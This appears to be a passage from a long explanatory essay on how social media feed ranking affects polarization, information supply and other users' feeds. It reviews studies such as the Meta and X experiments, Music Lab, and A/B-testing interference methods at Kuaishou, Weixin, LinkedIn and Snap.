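In the comparison of Twitter's ranked and chronological feeds mentioned earlier, Milli and colleagues asked 806 users in February 2023 about the top ten posts in each feed. The ranked posts expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards an opposing political group (0.24), and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17).

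Users wanted to see the algorithm's posts slightly more overall (0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political posts lower (0.18). Milli and colleagues therefore tried ranking the same posts by these ratings. The new selection contained fewer hostile posts, almost entirely because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. The share of posts that attacked the other side stayed about the same. Ranking a feed by what people say they want can therefore leave in much of the hostility that affects their opponents.

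The study measured what the algorithm selects and how viewers immediately react, both of which come before any change in *D*. Milli and colleagues note that the algorithm might already have affected the chronological posts by encouraging people to write angrier ones, in which case the comparison would understate its long-term influence. They also note that readers' feelings about their opponents may soon return to normal.

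In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether such posts change attitudes beyond the moment of reading. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 X users agreed to have their feeds reordered for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and software moved them up or down. Seeing fewer or more of these posts shifted participants' feelings towards the other party by two points on a 100-point scale.

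According to Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*, a change of that size had previously taken at least three years. The long-term trend supports the comparison. Cunningham reports that affective polarization in the US rose from about 25 to 50 points between 1978 and 2020, or 0.6 points a year. However, a ten-day experiment can't show whether the shift would last for years. It also measured only the participants' own attitudes. The people who wrote the hostile posts still reached almost all their usual readers, so they had no reason to write differently.

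In August 2026, Engadget covered a study of "ragebait", *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X let the researchers collect their feeds and said how important 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature, were to them. A language model identified the values expressed in each post.

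People tended to share the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But among these posts, the algorithm tended to promote those that expressed values the user cared less about. The correlation between a user's values and those in the promoted posts was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, but Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that conflicted with their values. X gives replies a lot of weight, so an angry reply may lead it to show the user more of what provoked them.

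This explanation is plausible but untested. The study was observational, and its data on users' own engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people. When asked why the mismatch was greater for Democrats, Epstein told Gault that X might have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might be more inclined to reply to posts they disagree with (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). X has also changed since 2024. Bier, its former head of product, has said that the amount of ragebait it recommends has fallen by an order of magnitude (IT之家, *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率*, 2026).

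Epstein and colleagues measured how well the selected posts matched the viewer's values, not whether the posts changed the viewer or the shared state. A poor match is not necessarily bad for public debate, since people who saw only posts that matched their own values would have little idea what others think. Whether the posts help people understand their opponents or just enrage them is a separate question.

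### What the null results can rule out

Researchers disagree about how much the Meta experiments show about social media's effect on society. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that experiments that randomise individuals can't rule out collective effects. Polarisation, for instance, develops through the way people treat one another, so changing the feeds of a few scattered users might have little effect even if changing everyone's would have a large one.

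The model above makes the point precisely. Suppose a person's hostility towards the other party is

hostility = *a* × (hostile posts in their own feed) + *b* × *D*

where *D* is now the general hostility of public debate. *D* is the same for both groups, so comparing them reveals *a* and nothing about *b*. If *a* is zero, an experiment will find no effect, however large *b* is.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also object that past exposure may have lasting effects. If long-time users of a language app stopped using it for a week, they would still speak the language, but that would not show that the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, three months with a different feed may not undo attitudes that formed over years. The X experiment fits this argument well, since switching the algorithm on changed opinions and switching it off did not change them back.

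Another problem is that the old ranking still affected what treated users saw. Participants with a chronological feed saw posts that their friends had found through the algorithm and reshared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think the reranking experiment on X was less affected by this, because the experiment moved hostile posts directly, wherever they came from.

They expect these problems generally to make measured effects too small, but accept that the opposite can happen. This expectation is reasonable for posts that friends pass on, because such posts make the two groups more alike. It does not apply to *D*, which drops out of the comparison whether *b* is positive, negative or zero. If an experiment could not have detected a harm to public debate, that is not evidence that the harm exists.

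According to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, the experimenters acknowledged some of these limits, suggesting that three months might be too short for effects on polarization to appear and that results from the US might not apply elsewhere. Nyhan and colleagues explain that they reduced exposure to like-minded sources, rather than increasing it, for ethical reasons. Their experiment therefore can't show what happens when someone first enters an echo chamber.

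The best defence of the experiments is that they found little support for a claim many critics had made, that hearing mainly from like-minded people makes a user more extreme. This claim is about *a*, and random assignment is the right way to test it. The interventions clearly changed what people saw, and the estimates were precise. The academics had registered their analysis plan before they had the data, and Meta could not block the results. Anyone who still blames the feed for polarization has to argue that its effects are slow or hard to reverse, or that they work through other people.

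The Meta experiments changed part of one person's exposure, on one platform, for about six weeks before the average survey response. Allowing for these limits and others, Cunningham roughly estimates that the total effect of social media is likely to be 10 to 20 times what the experiments would measure. If the true experimental effect were 0.03 standard deviations, at the edge of the confidence interval, the total would be 0.3 to 0.6. Affective polarization in the US grew by 1.1 standard deviations over about 40 years, so this would equal roughly 11 to 22 years of growth. A null result in these experiments is therefore compatible with a large effect on society.

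Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of the growth, which began about 20 years before social media existed. Other countries do not show a consistent rise, and partisan television and talk radio also reach large audiences. He also notes that between 1996 and 2012, polarization grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. This argument is weaker if *D* matters, because a more hostile public debate also reaches people offline. But this effect can't explain growth that came before social media, so his overall conclusion still seems sound for the US as a whole.

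### What the feed supplies and what people learn from it

The experiments also leave out how creators respond to ranking. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment" that gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone. A ranked feed could therefore persuade few people in the short term and still lead to more misinformation. If so, the small effects in the Meta experiments would be compatible with serious long-term risks.

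In the model, part of *F* works through creators. Users on chronological feeds would also see the changed posts, so an experiment that compares two feeds in the same year would miss the change. Clementson's commentary explains how such an effect could arise but does not establish its size. Munger, a political scientist, goes further in his newsletter and calls audience feedback to producers "by far the largest effect" of social media. He bases this claim on his own model of supply and demand.

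In a draft paper, Shen (2025) offers some quantitative support, concluding that platform algorithms play a central causal role in outlets' supply of politically slanted news. The analysis involves dynamic games, which are models of how competitors respond to one another over time, so the conclusion presumably depends on how well the model describes real outlets.

Even if the supply of posts stays the same, ranking can affect how well people learn from one another. *Feed for Good?* (Risco and Lleonart-Anguix, 2024) models users who post their views on a question, such as whether a vaccine works, and then read other people's posts. Users enjoy reading posts they agree with, and they are more likely to keep scrolling after a post they enjoyed. When they log off, they use what they have learned to decide what to do, such as whether to get vaccinated.

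The platform in the model maximizes the number of posts people read. It uses information about how similar users are to fill each feed with posts by people like the reader. As the platform grows, it finds ever closer matches, until each feed consists of near-copies of the reader's own opinion and users learn nothing from it. In standard models of social learning, by contrast, larger groups tend to learn better because they have more information between them.

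Readers learn little from additional posts that nearly copy one another, as a calculation with made-up numbers shows. Suppose each post is an estimate of how well the vaccine works, with an error whose variance is 1. If the errors of ten posts are unrelated, the variance of their average is 0.1. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 0.9 + 0.1/10 = 0.91, so posts from ten similar people are hardly more informative than a post from one.

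Much of this loss falls on the reader, who makes a worse decision, so part of the problem with the model's ranking is that it is myopic. Other people are harmed when the decision affects them, as decisions about vaccination and voting do. They also lose a source of reliable information, because the reader has learned nothing new to pass on.

The model's assumption that agreement keeps people scrolling fits some platforms better than others. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained more content from politically mixed sources than the ranked one, as the model predicts. On X, Epstein and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted posts that conflicted with users' values. If disagreement is more engaging there, the feed may offer more varied views than the model predicts, but users who reply only to argue might not learn much from them.

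### Links that nobody has measured

Finding the effect of a ranking system through *D* would require knowing how it changes what people see across all feeds, how those changes alter the shared discussion, and how the altered discussion affects each person. The studies above provide some evidence on the first of these. Gauthier and colleagues found that on X in 2023, news organizations wrote 27% of the posts in chronological feeds and 11% of those in algorithmic feeds. Political activists wrote 22% and 27%, respectively.

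None of these studies measured the effect on the discussion. With fewer news reports in millions of feeds, people might talk less about the subjects those reports cover, or they might hear about them from television instead. Cunningham guesses that social media accounts for about a quarter of Americans' exposure to political news, so a change in feeds might alter the national agenda only slightly. None of the experiments changed the ranking for a whole community and compared its agenda with another's.

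Similarly, the experiments asked participants about their own attitudes towards parties and policies, not about what they thought other people believed. To test whether ranking makes people misjudge the public, researchers would have to ask this and compare the answers with what others say. Even then, they would find only differences between viewers with different feeds, not how many supporters of the cycle lane keep quiet because their neighbours' feeds make opposition look universal.

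The effect of the discussion on each person is also unknown. Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile posts in someone's own feed can make that person feel colder towards the other party. None of the experiments addressed how much worse off Ben is when strangers feel colder towards his party, or how much of that comes from their feeds.

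## One user's clicks as training data for other users' feeds

Ana and Ben can affect each other's feeds without any contact, even if they live in different countries and follow none of the same accounts. If Ana watches a cooking video to the end, the platform adds to the video's view count and records the view as training data for the ranking model. Both can change what Ben sees the next day. A local ranker gives no weight to this effect on Ben.

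### Trying out a new video

Exploration means showing people an item partly to find out how good it is. Suppose 100 users with the same tastes open an app one after another, and each watches one video. An old video is worth 0.50 to every viewer. A new one is worth 0.80 with probability 0.4 and 0.20 with probability 0.6, so its expected value is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.44.

A ranker that picks the video with the highest estimated value shows the first user the old video. It learns nothing about the new one, so it shows every later user the old video too.

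If the first user gets the new video instead, she loses 0.06 on average. But if her reaction shows what the video is worth, every later user gets the better of the two videos, which is worth 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.62 on average, a gain of 0.12 each. One reaction will rarely be enough to show this, so the table also includes a test that needs 20 viewers.

| Policy | Expected total for 100 users |
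|---|---|
| Always show the best guess | 50.0 |
| Test the new video on 1 user | 61.8 |
| Test the new video on 20 users | 58.4 |

The 20 testers lose a total of 1.2, so the longer test is worthwhile only if more than ten other people will choose between the videos afterwards. It may not be worthwhile for a news clip that will be out of date within an hour.

Very little of the benefit goes to the testers. Feeds such as X's filter out posts that a user has already seen, so Ana gains nothing when the platform learns more about a video she has just watched. She might gain if it learns something about her tastes or about the video's creator. A ranker with a long time horizon could count that gain to Ana, but it would still leave out the gain to the other 99 users.

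When a platform ranks videos by its best guess of how users will react, it corrects guesses that are too high but not ones that are too low. If it overrates a new video, it shows the video, records the poor reactions and lowers the guess. If it underrates the video, nobody sees it, so there are no reactions to raise the guess.

Because real users have different tastes, the platform's best guess for the new video may be above 0.50 for a few enthusiasts. The platform then learns from them without giving them a worse recommendation. Platforms also explore on purpose. Kwai's system finds 200 early viewers for each new video to encourage creators, and it explores as a by-product.

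### Users who can refuse

The example assumes that the first user watches whatever is recommended to her, but people choosing a restaurant or a film can ignore a recommendation. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, study how a platform can still get them to explore.

In their example, people arrive one at a time and choose between two options with fixed but unknown values. Option 1 is equally likely to be worth anything from −1 to 5, so it averages 2. Option 2 is equally likely to be worth anything from −5 to 5, so it averages 0. The first person picks option 1. If the platform publishes the result, the second person tries option 2 only if option 1 turned out to be worth less than 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise everyone stays with option 1, even if option 2 is better.

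The platform can do better by hiding the result and recommending option 2 whenever option 1 was worth less than 1. Someone who gets this recommendation knows only that option 1 is worth between −1 and 1. The average of that range is 0, the same as for option 2, so they have no reason to refuse. This doubles the chance that someone tests option 2, to one in three. The platform can get later users to test option 2 even when option 1 is worth more than 1, because for them the recommendation might mean that someone has already tried option 2 and found it better.

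Kremer and colleagues prove that under the best policy of this kind, only a limited number of people take part in exploration, no matter how many come after them. As the number of people grows, the average loss per person, compared with a platform that could give orders, approaches zero. But always giving the most accurate current recommendation leads to too little exploration in the long run.

Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, reach a similar conclusion for a new film that nobody would choose to watch without a recommendation. The best policy is to recommend it to some early users without evidence that it is good, but not to so many that people stop believing recommendations. For example, the film might have a 45% chance of being good when viewers need at least a 50% chance to find it worth watching. If the platform's own research recognizes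 a good film one time in five and never mistakes a bad one for good, then by their formula the platform can recommend the film to up to about 47% of the first audience even when its research hasn't shown the film to be good.

A feed that plays the next video automatically needs less cooperation from users to test videos. Users can still swipe away or close the app, so a platform that tests too many poor videos will lose some users.

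### Popularity in parallel worlds

Once a platform has some data on an item, the earliest reactions can have too much influence. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) examined this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They used Music Lab, a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

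The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Each world began with no downloads and had about 700 visitors in each run of the experiment. The songs were the same everywhere and the visitors were alike on average, so the worlds could differ only through chance and the influence of earlier visitors on later ones.

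In the first run, each visitor saw the songs in a random order. In the second, visitors in the eight worlds saw them ranked by downloads, most popular first. In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also varied more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group. Both differences were larger in the second run. Songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly, and those it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

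The sorted list in the second run was a simple recommender whose only training data were other people's downloads. The average visitor listened to fewer than four songs, so a place near the top probably mattered a great deal. But the two runs also differed in page layout and participants (36% were female in the first and 74% in the second), so comparing them does not isolate the effect of sorting.

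According to MIT News, a later reanalysis suggested that the unpredictability may have come as much from how the sites were organized as from social influence. *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, by Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, also reports experimental evidence that social influence need not make success unpredictable. If so, a platform can partly control how much early clicks determine later feeds, because it chooses the order in which people see items.

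In *Leading the Herd astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the experimenters inverted the songs' popularity, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time. But early accidents may also fade. Van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed the Music Lab data in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* and found that gaps between popularity and quality had largely closed during the trials and still seemed to be closing when they ended.

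Van de Rijt's explanation is that people only partly follow the crowd. Suppose 15% of people would choose option A if left alone, but 95% of the first group happen to choose it. If the next group goes halfway between its own taste and the crowd, 55% choose A. With groups of equal size, A's overall share falls to 75%, so 45% of the third group choose it, and its lead continues to shrink. In his own experiment, which ran for longer, the better option eventually led in every trial.

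This argument holds only if people can find the unpopular option. On Music Lab, all 48 songs remained available. X's feed shows 35 posts out of a few thousand candidates, and a post that never reaches the 35 has no chance to recover.

Popularity counts can affect what people make as well as what they choose. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,008 people took turns picking a small black-and-white image from a collection, altering it and adding the result. Half of the 128 separate collections showed how often people had already picked each image. In those collections, success was more unequal (a Gini coefficient of 0.69 against 0.61, where 0 is complete equality), the images were less varied, and people made smaller changes. Raters found the images less creative for most of the experiment,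 though this difference shrank or reversed towards the end.

### A campaign that changed later feeds

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a fixed bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The bonus ended once a user had received one of the videos. A typical feed contains about 400 videos a day.

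Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 control users. About 18% of the treated group and 2% of the control group received a reminder. The treated group then spent more time on the app, especially at night, and its feeds changed.

| Outcome, treated compared with control | Campaign week | Following eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app, 1 to 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% |
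| Total time in the app | +2.18% | about +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no detectable effect |
| Games, share of recommended videos | +3.85% | +3.89% |
| Celebrity entertainment, share | +1.46% | +0.58% |
| Current affairs and news, share | −1.83% | −1.29% |
| Books, share | −2.42% | −2.41% |

The changes in shares are relative, so games rose from 3.92% of recommended videos to about 4.07%.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had the same problem as the ranker with the new video, in that it had shown some users too little celebrity content to estimate how much they liked it. The campaign forced it to explore, and it updated their feeds accordingly. In support, they found that a category tended to gain more if it had often appeared in the same feeds as celebrity content before the campaign.

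This evidence is indirect, since the researchers observed the feeds and not the model's update. Treated users also watched more at night, which could have shifted the mix if people prefer games to books at 3 a.m. The main analysis treats each user's days as independent observations, which makes small changes in the shares look more certain than they are.

The study also compares treated users' later feeds with those of control users, so it mainly measures how people's reactions affect their own feeds. The platform trains on everyone's reactions together, so the treated group's clicks could have changed the control group's feeds too, a form of interference called symbiosis bias. Luo and colleagues argue that this spillover was limited because few users were treated and each feed depends mostly on its own user's history, but they did not measure the spillover.

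### Clicking for someone else's benefit

Some users know that their clicks affect strangers' feeds and choose what to click accordingly. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Activists have organized such efforts to promote creators they believe the algorithm suppresses.

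Fedorova and colleagues model a recommender that learns only the strongest patterns in users' engagement because its data is limited. Coordinated engagement can help when a majority likes popular items, a minority with sufficiently different tastes likes niche items, and the recommender explores too little to learn what the minority wants.

A simplified version has 100 users who like only a popular song and 16 who like only a niche one. If engagement with a favourite counts as 1, the strength of each pattern (its singular value) is the square root of its number of users, which is 10 for the popular song and 4 for the niche one. A recommender that picks up only patterns stronger than 5 misses the minority's taste and recommends the popular song to all 116 users.

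Now 30 majority users also start engaging with the niche song. If their engagement level is above about 0.71, the second pattern's strength exceeds 5, and the 16 minority users get the song they like. Above 1, the recommender would estimate that the 30 prefer the niche song. Between these levels, the minority's recommendations improve and nobody's get worse. The platform also benefits, because recommendations are more accurate and engagement is higher.

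Fedorova and colleagues used data from the book site Goodreads to simulate a campaign for ten niche books and their authors. Recommendations improved significantly for the readers the campaign was meant to help, with very little effect on overall accuracy. But the campaign included 80% of the users who mainly read popular books, far more than most real movements could recruit. The method also works through engagement alone, so a network of bots could use it to promote things to people who don't want them.

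### What the platform can trace

Ana's clicks affect Ben's feed entirely through the platform's own systems, so the platform can log each step: what she saw, what she did, which data went into each version of the model and how that version ranked the posts in Ben's feed. The platform could also train a second copy of the model without the data from a group of users and compare the feeds that the two copies would give everyone else. By contrast, it cannot observe much of what happens when Ana passes on a rumour in conversation or a party changes its tone.

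This comparison would show how the group's data changed other people's feeds, but the platform would still have to predict or test how people respond to those changes. The logs also contain no reactions to videos that nobody saw, so the platform would have to show some of those videos to people to measure what users lose when it explores too little.

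## What standard A/B tests miss

Testing a new ranking before launch could in principle reveal cross-user effects that the ranking score leaves out, but the standard A/B test is poorly suited to this because its two groups share one platform. Users in both groups read each other's posts, compete for the same attention and supply data to the same models. If an effect reaches both groups equally, it disappears when analysts subtract one group's average from the other's.

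### Why spillovers cancel

In the linear model of contagion, where users post more when their friends do, a launch gives the average user the direct effect of their own treatment plus a gain from everyone else's treatment. A standard A/B test misses the second gain, which equals the launch effect minus the direct effect.

Trencséni derives what a test reports when the platform treats a random share *p* of users. Influences add up in a linear model, so the average user gets a fraction *p* of the gain that would come from other people after a launch. Treated users get the direct effect as well:

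- control user's gain = *p* × (launch effect − direct effect)
- treated user's gain = *p* × (launch effect − direct effect) + direct effect

The first term is the same in both groups, because whether the platform treats Ana doesn't affect whether it treats her friends. Subtracting one line from the other therefore leaves only the direct effect, for any *p*. The table shows this for a peer-effect product *νρ* of 0.9, a direct effect of 0.05 and a launch effect of 0.50.

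| Share treated | Control user's gain | Treated user's gain | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.405 | 0.455 | 0.05 |

On networks without hubs, the test measures about 1 − *νρ* of the launch effect, which is a tenth when *νρ* is 0.9 and half when it is 0.5. Hubs reduce this share even if users respond just as strongly to each post. With a peer effect of 0.015, the test measures about 70% of the launch effect on the network without hubs and about 42% on the network with hubs where *ρ* is 2.6 times the average number of friends.

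Shielding the control group from spillovers would not help much in a small test. In the first row of the table, it would raise the estimate from 0.05 to 0.095, still far below 0.50. Most of the gap exists because treated users have mostly untreated friends, so they gain much less than they would after a launch.

Running the test for longer does not help either. If the platform treated everyone, the gain in this example would grow from 0.05 on the first day to 0.33 on the tenth and 0.48 on the thirtieth, as the extra posting spread from friend to friend. In the test, that spread reaches both groups equally, so the difference between them stays near 0.05. A longer test measures the direct effect more precisely, but that effect is a shrinking share of the gain from a full launch.

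The result of an A/B test depends on the share of users treated when people adopt a feature, such as group chats, only once enough of their friends have. The test measures almost the whole launch effect below a critical share, because few control users adopt the feature, but almost no effect above it, because nearly all of them do. If the difference between the groups shrinks as the platform treats more people, the feature is probably spreading to the control group.

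### Competition for the same viewers

The linear test shows the correct direction of the launch effect but the wrong size. When creators compete for places in a feed, a test can also show the wrong direction.

Suppose a platform fills 100 slots, choosing for each between a video by a treated creator and one by a control creator. The new algorithm gives treated videos higher scores but is worse at matching videos to viewers. Treated videos win 56 slots and viewers watch each for 9.5 minutes, while control videos win 44 and viewers watch each for 10 minutes. The totals are 532 and 440 minutes, so the new algorithm appears to increase viewing by 21%. After a launch, all videos would get the higher scores, so no creator would gain slots from another, and total viewing would fall from 1,000 minutes to 950.

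In *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024) report a reversal of this kind on Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video platform. They tested a new algorithm for placing videos that creators pay to promote. To find out what a full launch would do, they randomly divided viewers and creators into three equal groups, and viewers could see promoted videos only from creators in their own group. In the first group, they ran an ordinary A/B test, applying the new algorithm to half of the creators. They used the new algorithm for everyone in the second group and the old one for everyone in the third. The experiment covered about a million videos over eight days in May and June 2024.

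| Outcome | Treated and control creators in the first sub-universe | Second and third sub-universes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gain | No detectable effect |
| 2 | Gain | Loss |
| 3 | Gain | Gain |

For the second outcome, both the apparent gain and the loss were statistically significant, so a platform that relied on the ordinary test would have launched a worse algorithm.

In the first sub-universe, treated videos got 56% of the showings although only half the creators were treated. Analysts can correct for this by dividing each group's engagement by its number of showings, which would give the right answer in the example with 100 slots. On Weixin, the corrected estimate still had the wrong sign because the treated videos also reached different people. Four characteristics that predict engagement differed by 7 to 9% between the two audiences.

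Zhan and colleagues say only that all three outcomes measured viewer engagement. Each sub-universe contained only a third of the market, so the benchmark may not show how the new algorithm would work at full size. But the ordinary test ran in a sub-universe of the same size, so size alone can't explain why the two comparisons disagree.

### Learning from the other group's data

A platform can avoid this competition by assigning viewers, rather than creators, to groups, but the two groups' feeds are still linked through the training data. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the error that results when two algorithms in a test learn from each other's data "symbiosis bias".

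In the earlier example, the old video is worth 0.50, and the new one is worth 0.44 on average to its first viewer. Later viewers can get the better of the two, which is worth 0.62 on average. Suppose 50 treated users have a ranker that tries the new video on its first user, 50 control users have one that never explores, and both rankers learn from everybody's reactions. If the user who tries the new video comes before everyone else, the treated group averages 0.616 and the control group 0.620. Exploration looks slightly harmful in this test, but launching it for all 100 users would raise the average from 0.50 to 0.618.

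The control ranker does well in this test only because it uses data from the treated ranker's exploration. Brennan and colleagues find in their models that the bias is often lopsided, with one algorithm benefiting more than the other from its competitor's data.

They also looked for symbiosis bias in a large recommender's test that assigned whole countries to treatment or control. The treatment boosted recently published content. During the test, control countries engaged more with the boosted content if their earlier viewing had overlapped more with that of the treated countries. One would expect this if the recommender had used reactions in the treated countries to choose what to show in the control countries. However, overlap was not randomly assigned, and countries with similar tastes might have taken to the same new videos anyway.

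The simplest remedy is a data-diverted test, in which each algorithm trains only on its own group's reactions. In the example, the control ranker would then stay at 0.50 and the test would show a gain of 0.116, close to the true 0.118. However, each model has less data than it would after a launch, which reduces performance more for a model that needs a lot of data or has the smaller group. Platforms can equalize the groups by leaving the remaining users out of the comparison, but both models will still be short of data. Separating the data also doesn't remove the effects of posts and messages that pass between the groups.

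### Keeping friends in the same group

In a cluster-randomised test, the platform divides the social network into clusters of closely connected users and assigns all users in a cluster to the same group. Treated users then have more treated friends, as they would after a launch.

How much this helps depends on *φ*, the share of friendships that stay inside clusters. In the linear model without hubs, friends in other clusters affect both groups alike and cancel. Friends in the same cluster carry the difference *d* between the groups, so

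*d* = direct effect + *νρφ* × *d*

and *d* is the direct effect divided by 1 − *νρφ*. The launch effect is the direct effect divided by 1 − *νρ*. The table shows how much of it the test reports.

| Friendships inside clusters | *νρ* = 0.5 | *νρ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| 45% | 65% | 17% |
| 90% | 91% | 53% |

When contagion is strong, even tests with very good clusters miss nearly half of the effect. In Trencséni's simulations, clusters reduced the total error on networks with communities. Large clusters increased it on networks with hubs, because they kept few friendships together and because a few big units differ more by chance.

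*Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou, the company behind Kwai, ran a standard test and a cluster test of the same change at the same time. To encourage sharing, the company changed the ranking of videos and the order of friends' icons in the sharing panel. It divided about 370 million users into 73,340 clusters averaging 5,045 members.

| Outcome, treated compared with control | Standard test | Cluster test |
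|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | +7.8% | +26.6% |
| Users who shared at least once | +5.0% | +14.8% |
| Users who sent a message | +1.9% | +5.0% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.05% | +0.13% |

The paper is inconsistent about whether the standard test's retention figure was statistically significant. The other differences from control were significant in both tests.

Of the shares that treated users sent to people in the test, 50% went to other treated users in the standard test and 90% in the cluster test. The 90% figure overstates how well the cluster test separated the groups. Only 44.7% of all shares on Kuaishou stayed within a cluster, and many of the rest presumably went to people outside the test, who had no reason to share more in return. Even 26.6% may therefore understate the effect of a launch.

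The linear model can't fully explain the gap between the two tests. If 45% of influence stays inside clusters, the cluster test's estimate should be at most 1.8 times the standard test's, but on Kuaishou it was 3.4 times as large. Heavy sharers may be concentrated in close-knit clusters, or the treated clusters may have differed from the control clusters by chance. Kuaishou published no full-launch figures that could show which estimate was closer to the true effect.

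Clusters also make estimates less precise. On day 28, the unadjusted estimate for retention in Kuaishou's main app was +0.17%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.32% to +0.66%. Min and colleagues narrowed the interval to +0.001% to +0.24% by adjusting for differences they could predict from users' behaviour before the test. The adjustment removed 94% of the variance, but the result was still only just significant.

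### Creators and their audiences

A standard A/B test on viewers provides almost no information about how creators respond to a new ranking. If a random half of each creator's viewers get the new ranking, all creators receive the same mixture of feedback, so comparing them would show no effect however strongly they responded.

LinkedIn uses ego clusters for this purpose, each made up of one creator (the "ego") and people who view that creator's posts. In *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces*, Su and Yan (2026) randomly assign creators to two groups, then put each viewer in the group whose creators that viewer has seen more. Viewers in the treatment group get the new ranking, while the creators' own feeds stay the same. The analysts then compare the two groups of creators.

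The separation is incomplete because people follow many creators. Initially, about 30% of the views that creators in the treated group received came from viewers in the other group. Removing every creator for whom this share exceeded 20% eliminated 85% of creators but lowered the overall share only to 28.7%, because the viewers they shared with other creators remained. Su and Yan instead removed the creators with the highest shares in stages and reassigned their viewers each time. After five rounds, the overall share was 17.5%, with 1.83 million of 2.21 million creators and 35.7 million of 52.6 million viewers left.

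If the mixing is the same in both groups, treated creators then get 82.5% of their views from treated viewers and control creators get 17.5%. The difference is 65 percentage points instead of 100, so the test captures about 65% of the effect. Su and Yan correct for this by dividing the result by 0.65. That works if each treated viewer adds the same amount to a creator's response and the effect doesn't spread further, for instance from one creator to another. The first condition may not hold, since data from LinkedIn's earlier work on *Feedback Shaping* suggested that the first few reactions matter most to creators.

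The method also excludes the largest creators, because their audiences overlap with everybody else's. Analysts can give more weight to the included creators who most resemble them, but they still can't learn how the largest creators respond. In a 14-day test of a ranking that encouraged feedback, LinkedIn found significant increases in creators' retention and activity, and a follow-up estimate for the whole site was also positive. Su and Yan do not publish the sizes of these effects.

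### Dividing the platform in two

Two-sided separation, which Zhan and colleagues used as their benchmark, assigns both viewers and creators to groups and shows viewers only posts by creators in their own group. Kwai tested its creator-side recommender this way. The design stops creators in different groups from competing for the same viewers. If the platform also separates the training data by group, it removes symbiosis bias. But friends in different groups can still talk to each other.

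The main drawback of separating users is that each viewer has fewer posts to choose from. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, by separating users without changing the ranking. One group, with 10% of viewers, could see new and little-known posts from 70% of creators, while a second group of the same size could see them from only 10%. A third group contained 2% of viewers and 2% of creators.

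| Engagement with new and little-known posts, compared with the first group | 10% of creators | 2% of creators |
|---|---|---|
| Posts viewed | −1.2% | −7.6% |
| Viewing time | −12.3% | −29.8% |
| Posts watched to the end | −19.0% | −41.8% |

Effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large, because viewers still saw their usual posts from other sources. But creator tests often focus on new and little-known posts, so the losses affect the outcome being measured. Creators also noticed the smaller audiences, and in a matching comparison they submitted 2.4% fewer posts in the 10% group and 3.6% fewer in the 2% group.

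When both groups in a test are equally isolated, most of the loss from isolation cancels when they are compared. But the test measures the new ranking on a platform with less to choose from than the one where it will be used, which matters if the amount of choice affects how well the ranking works.

One might expect a huge platform to have plenty of good posts even in a small slice. Shen and colleagues argue that this depends on how rare the best matches are. If a viewer's engagement depends on the best available post and exceptional matches are common enough (a "heavy tail"), keeping a fraction *p* of creators loses

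1 − *p*^(1/*α*)

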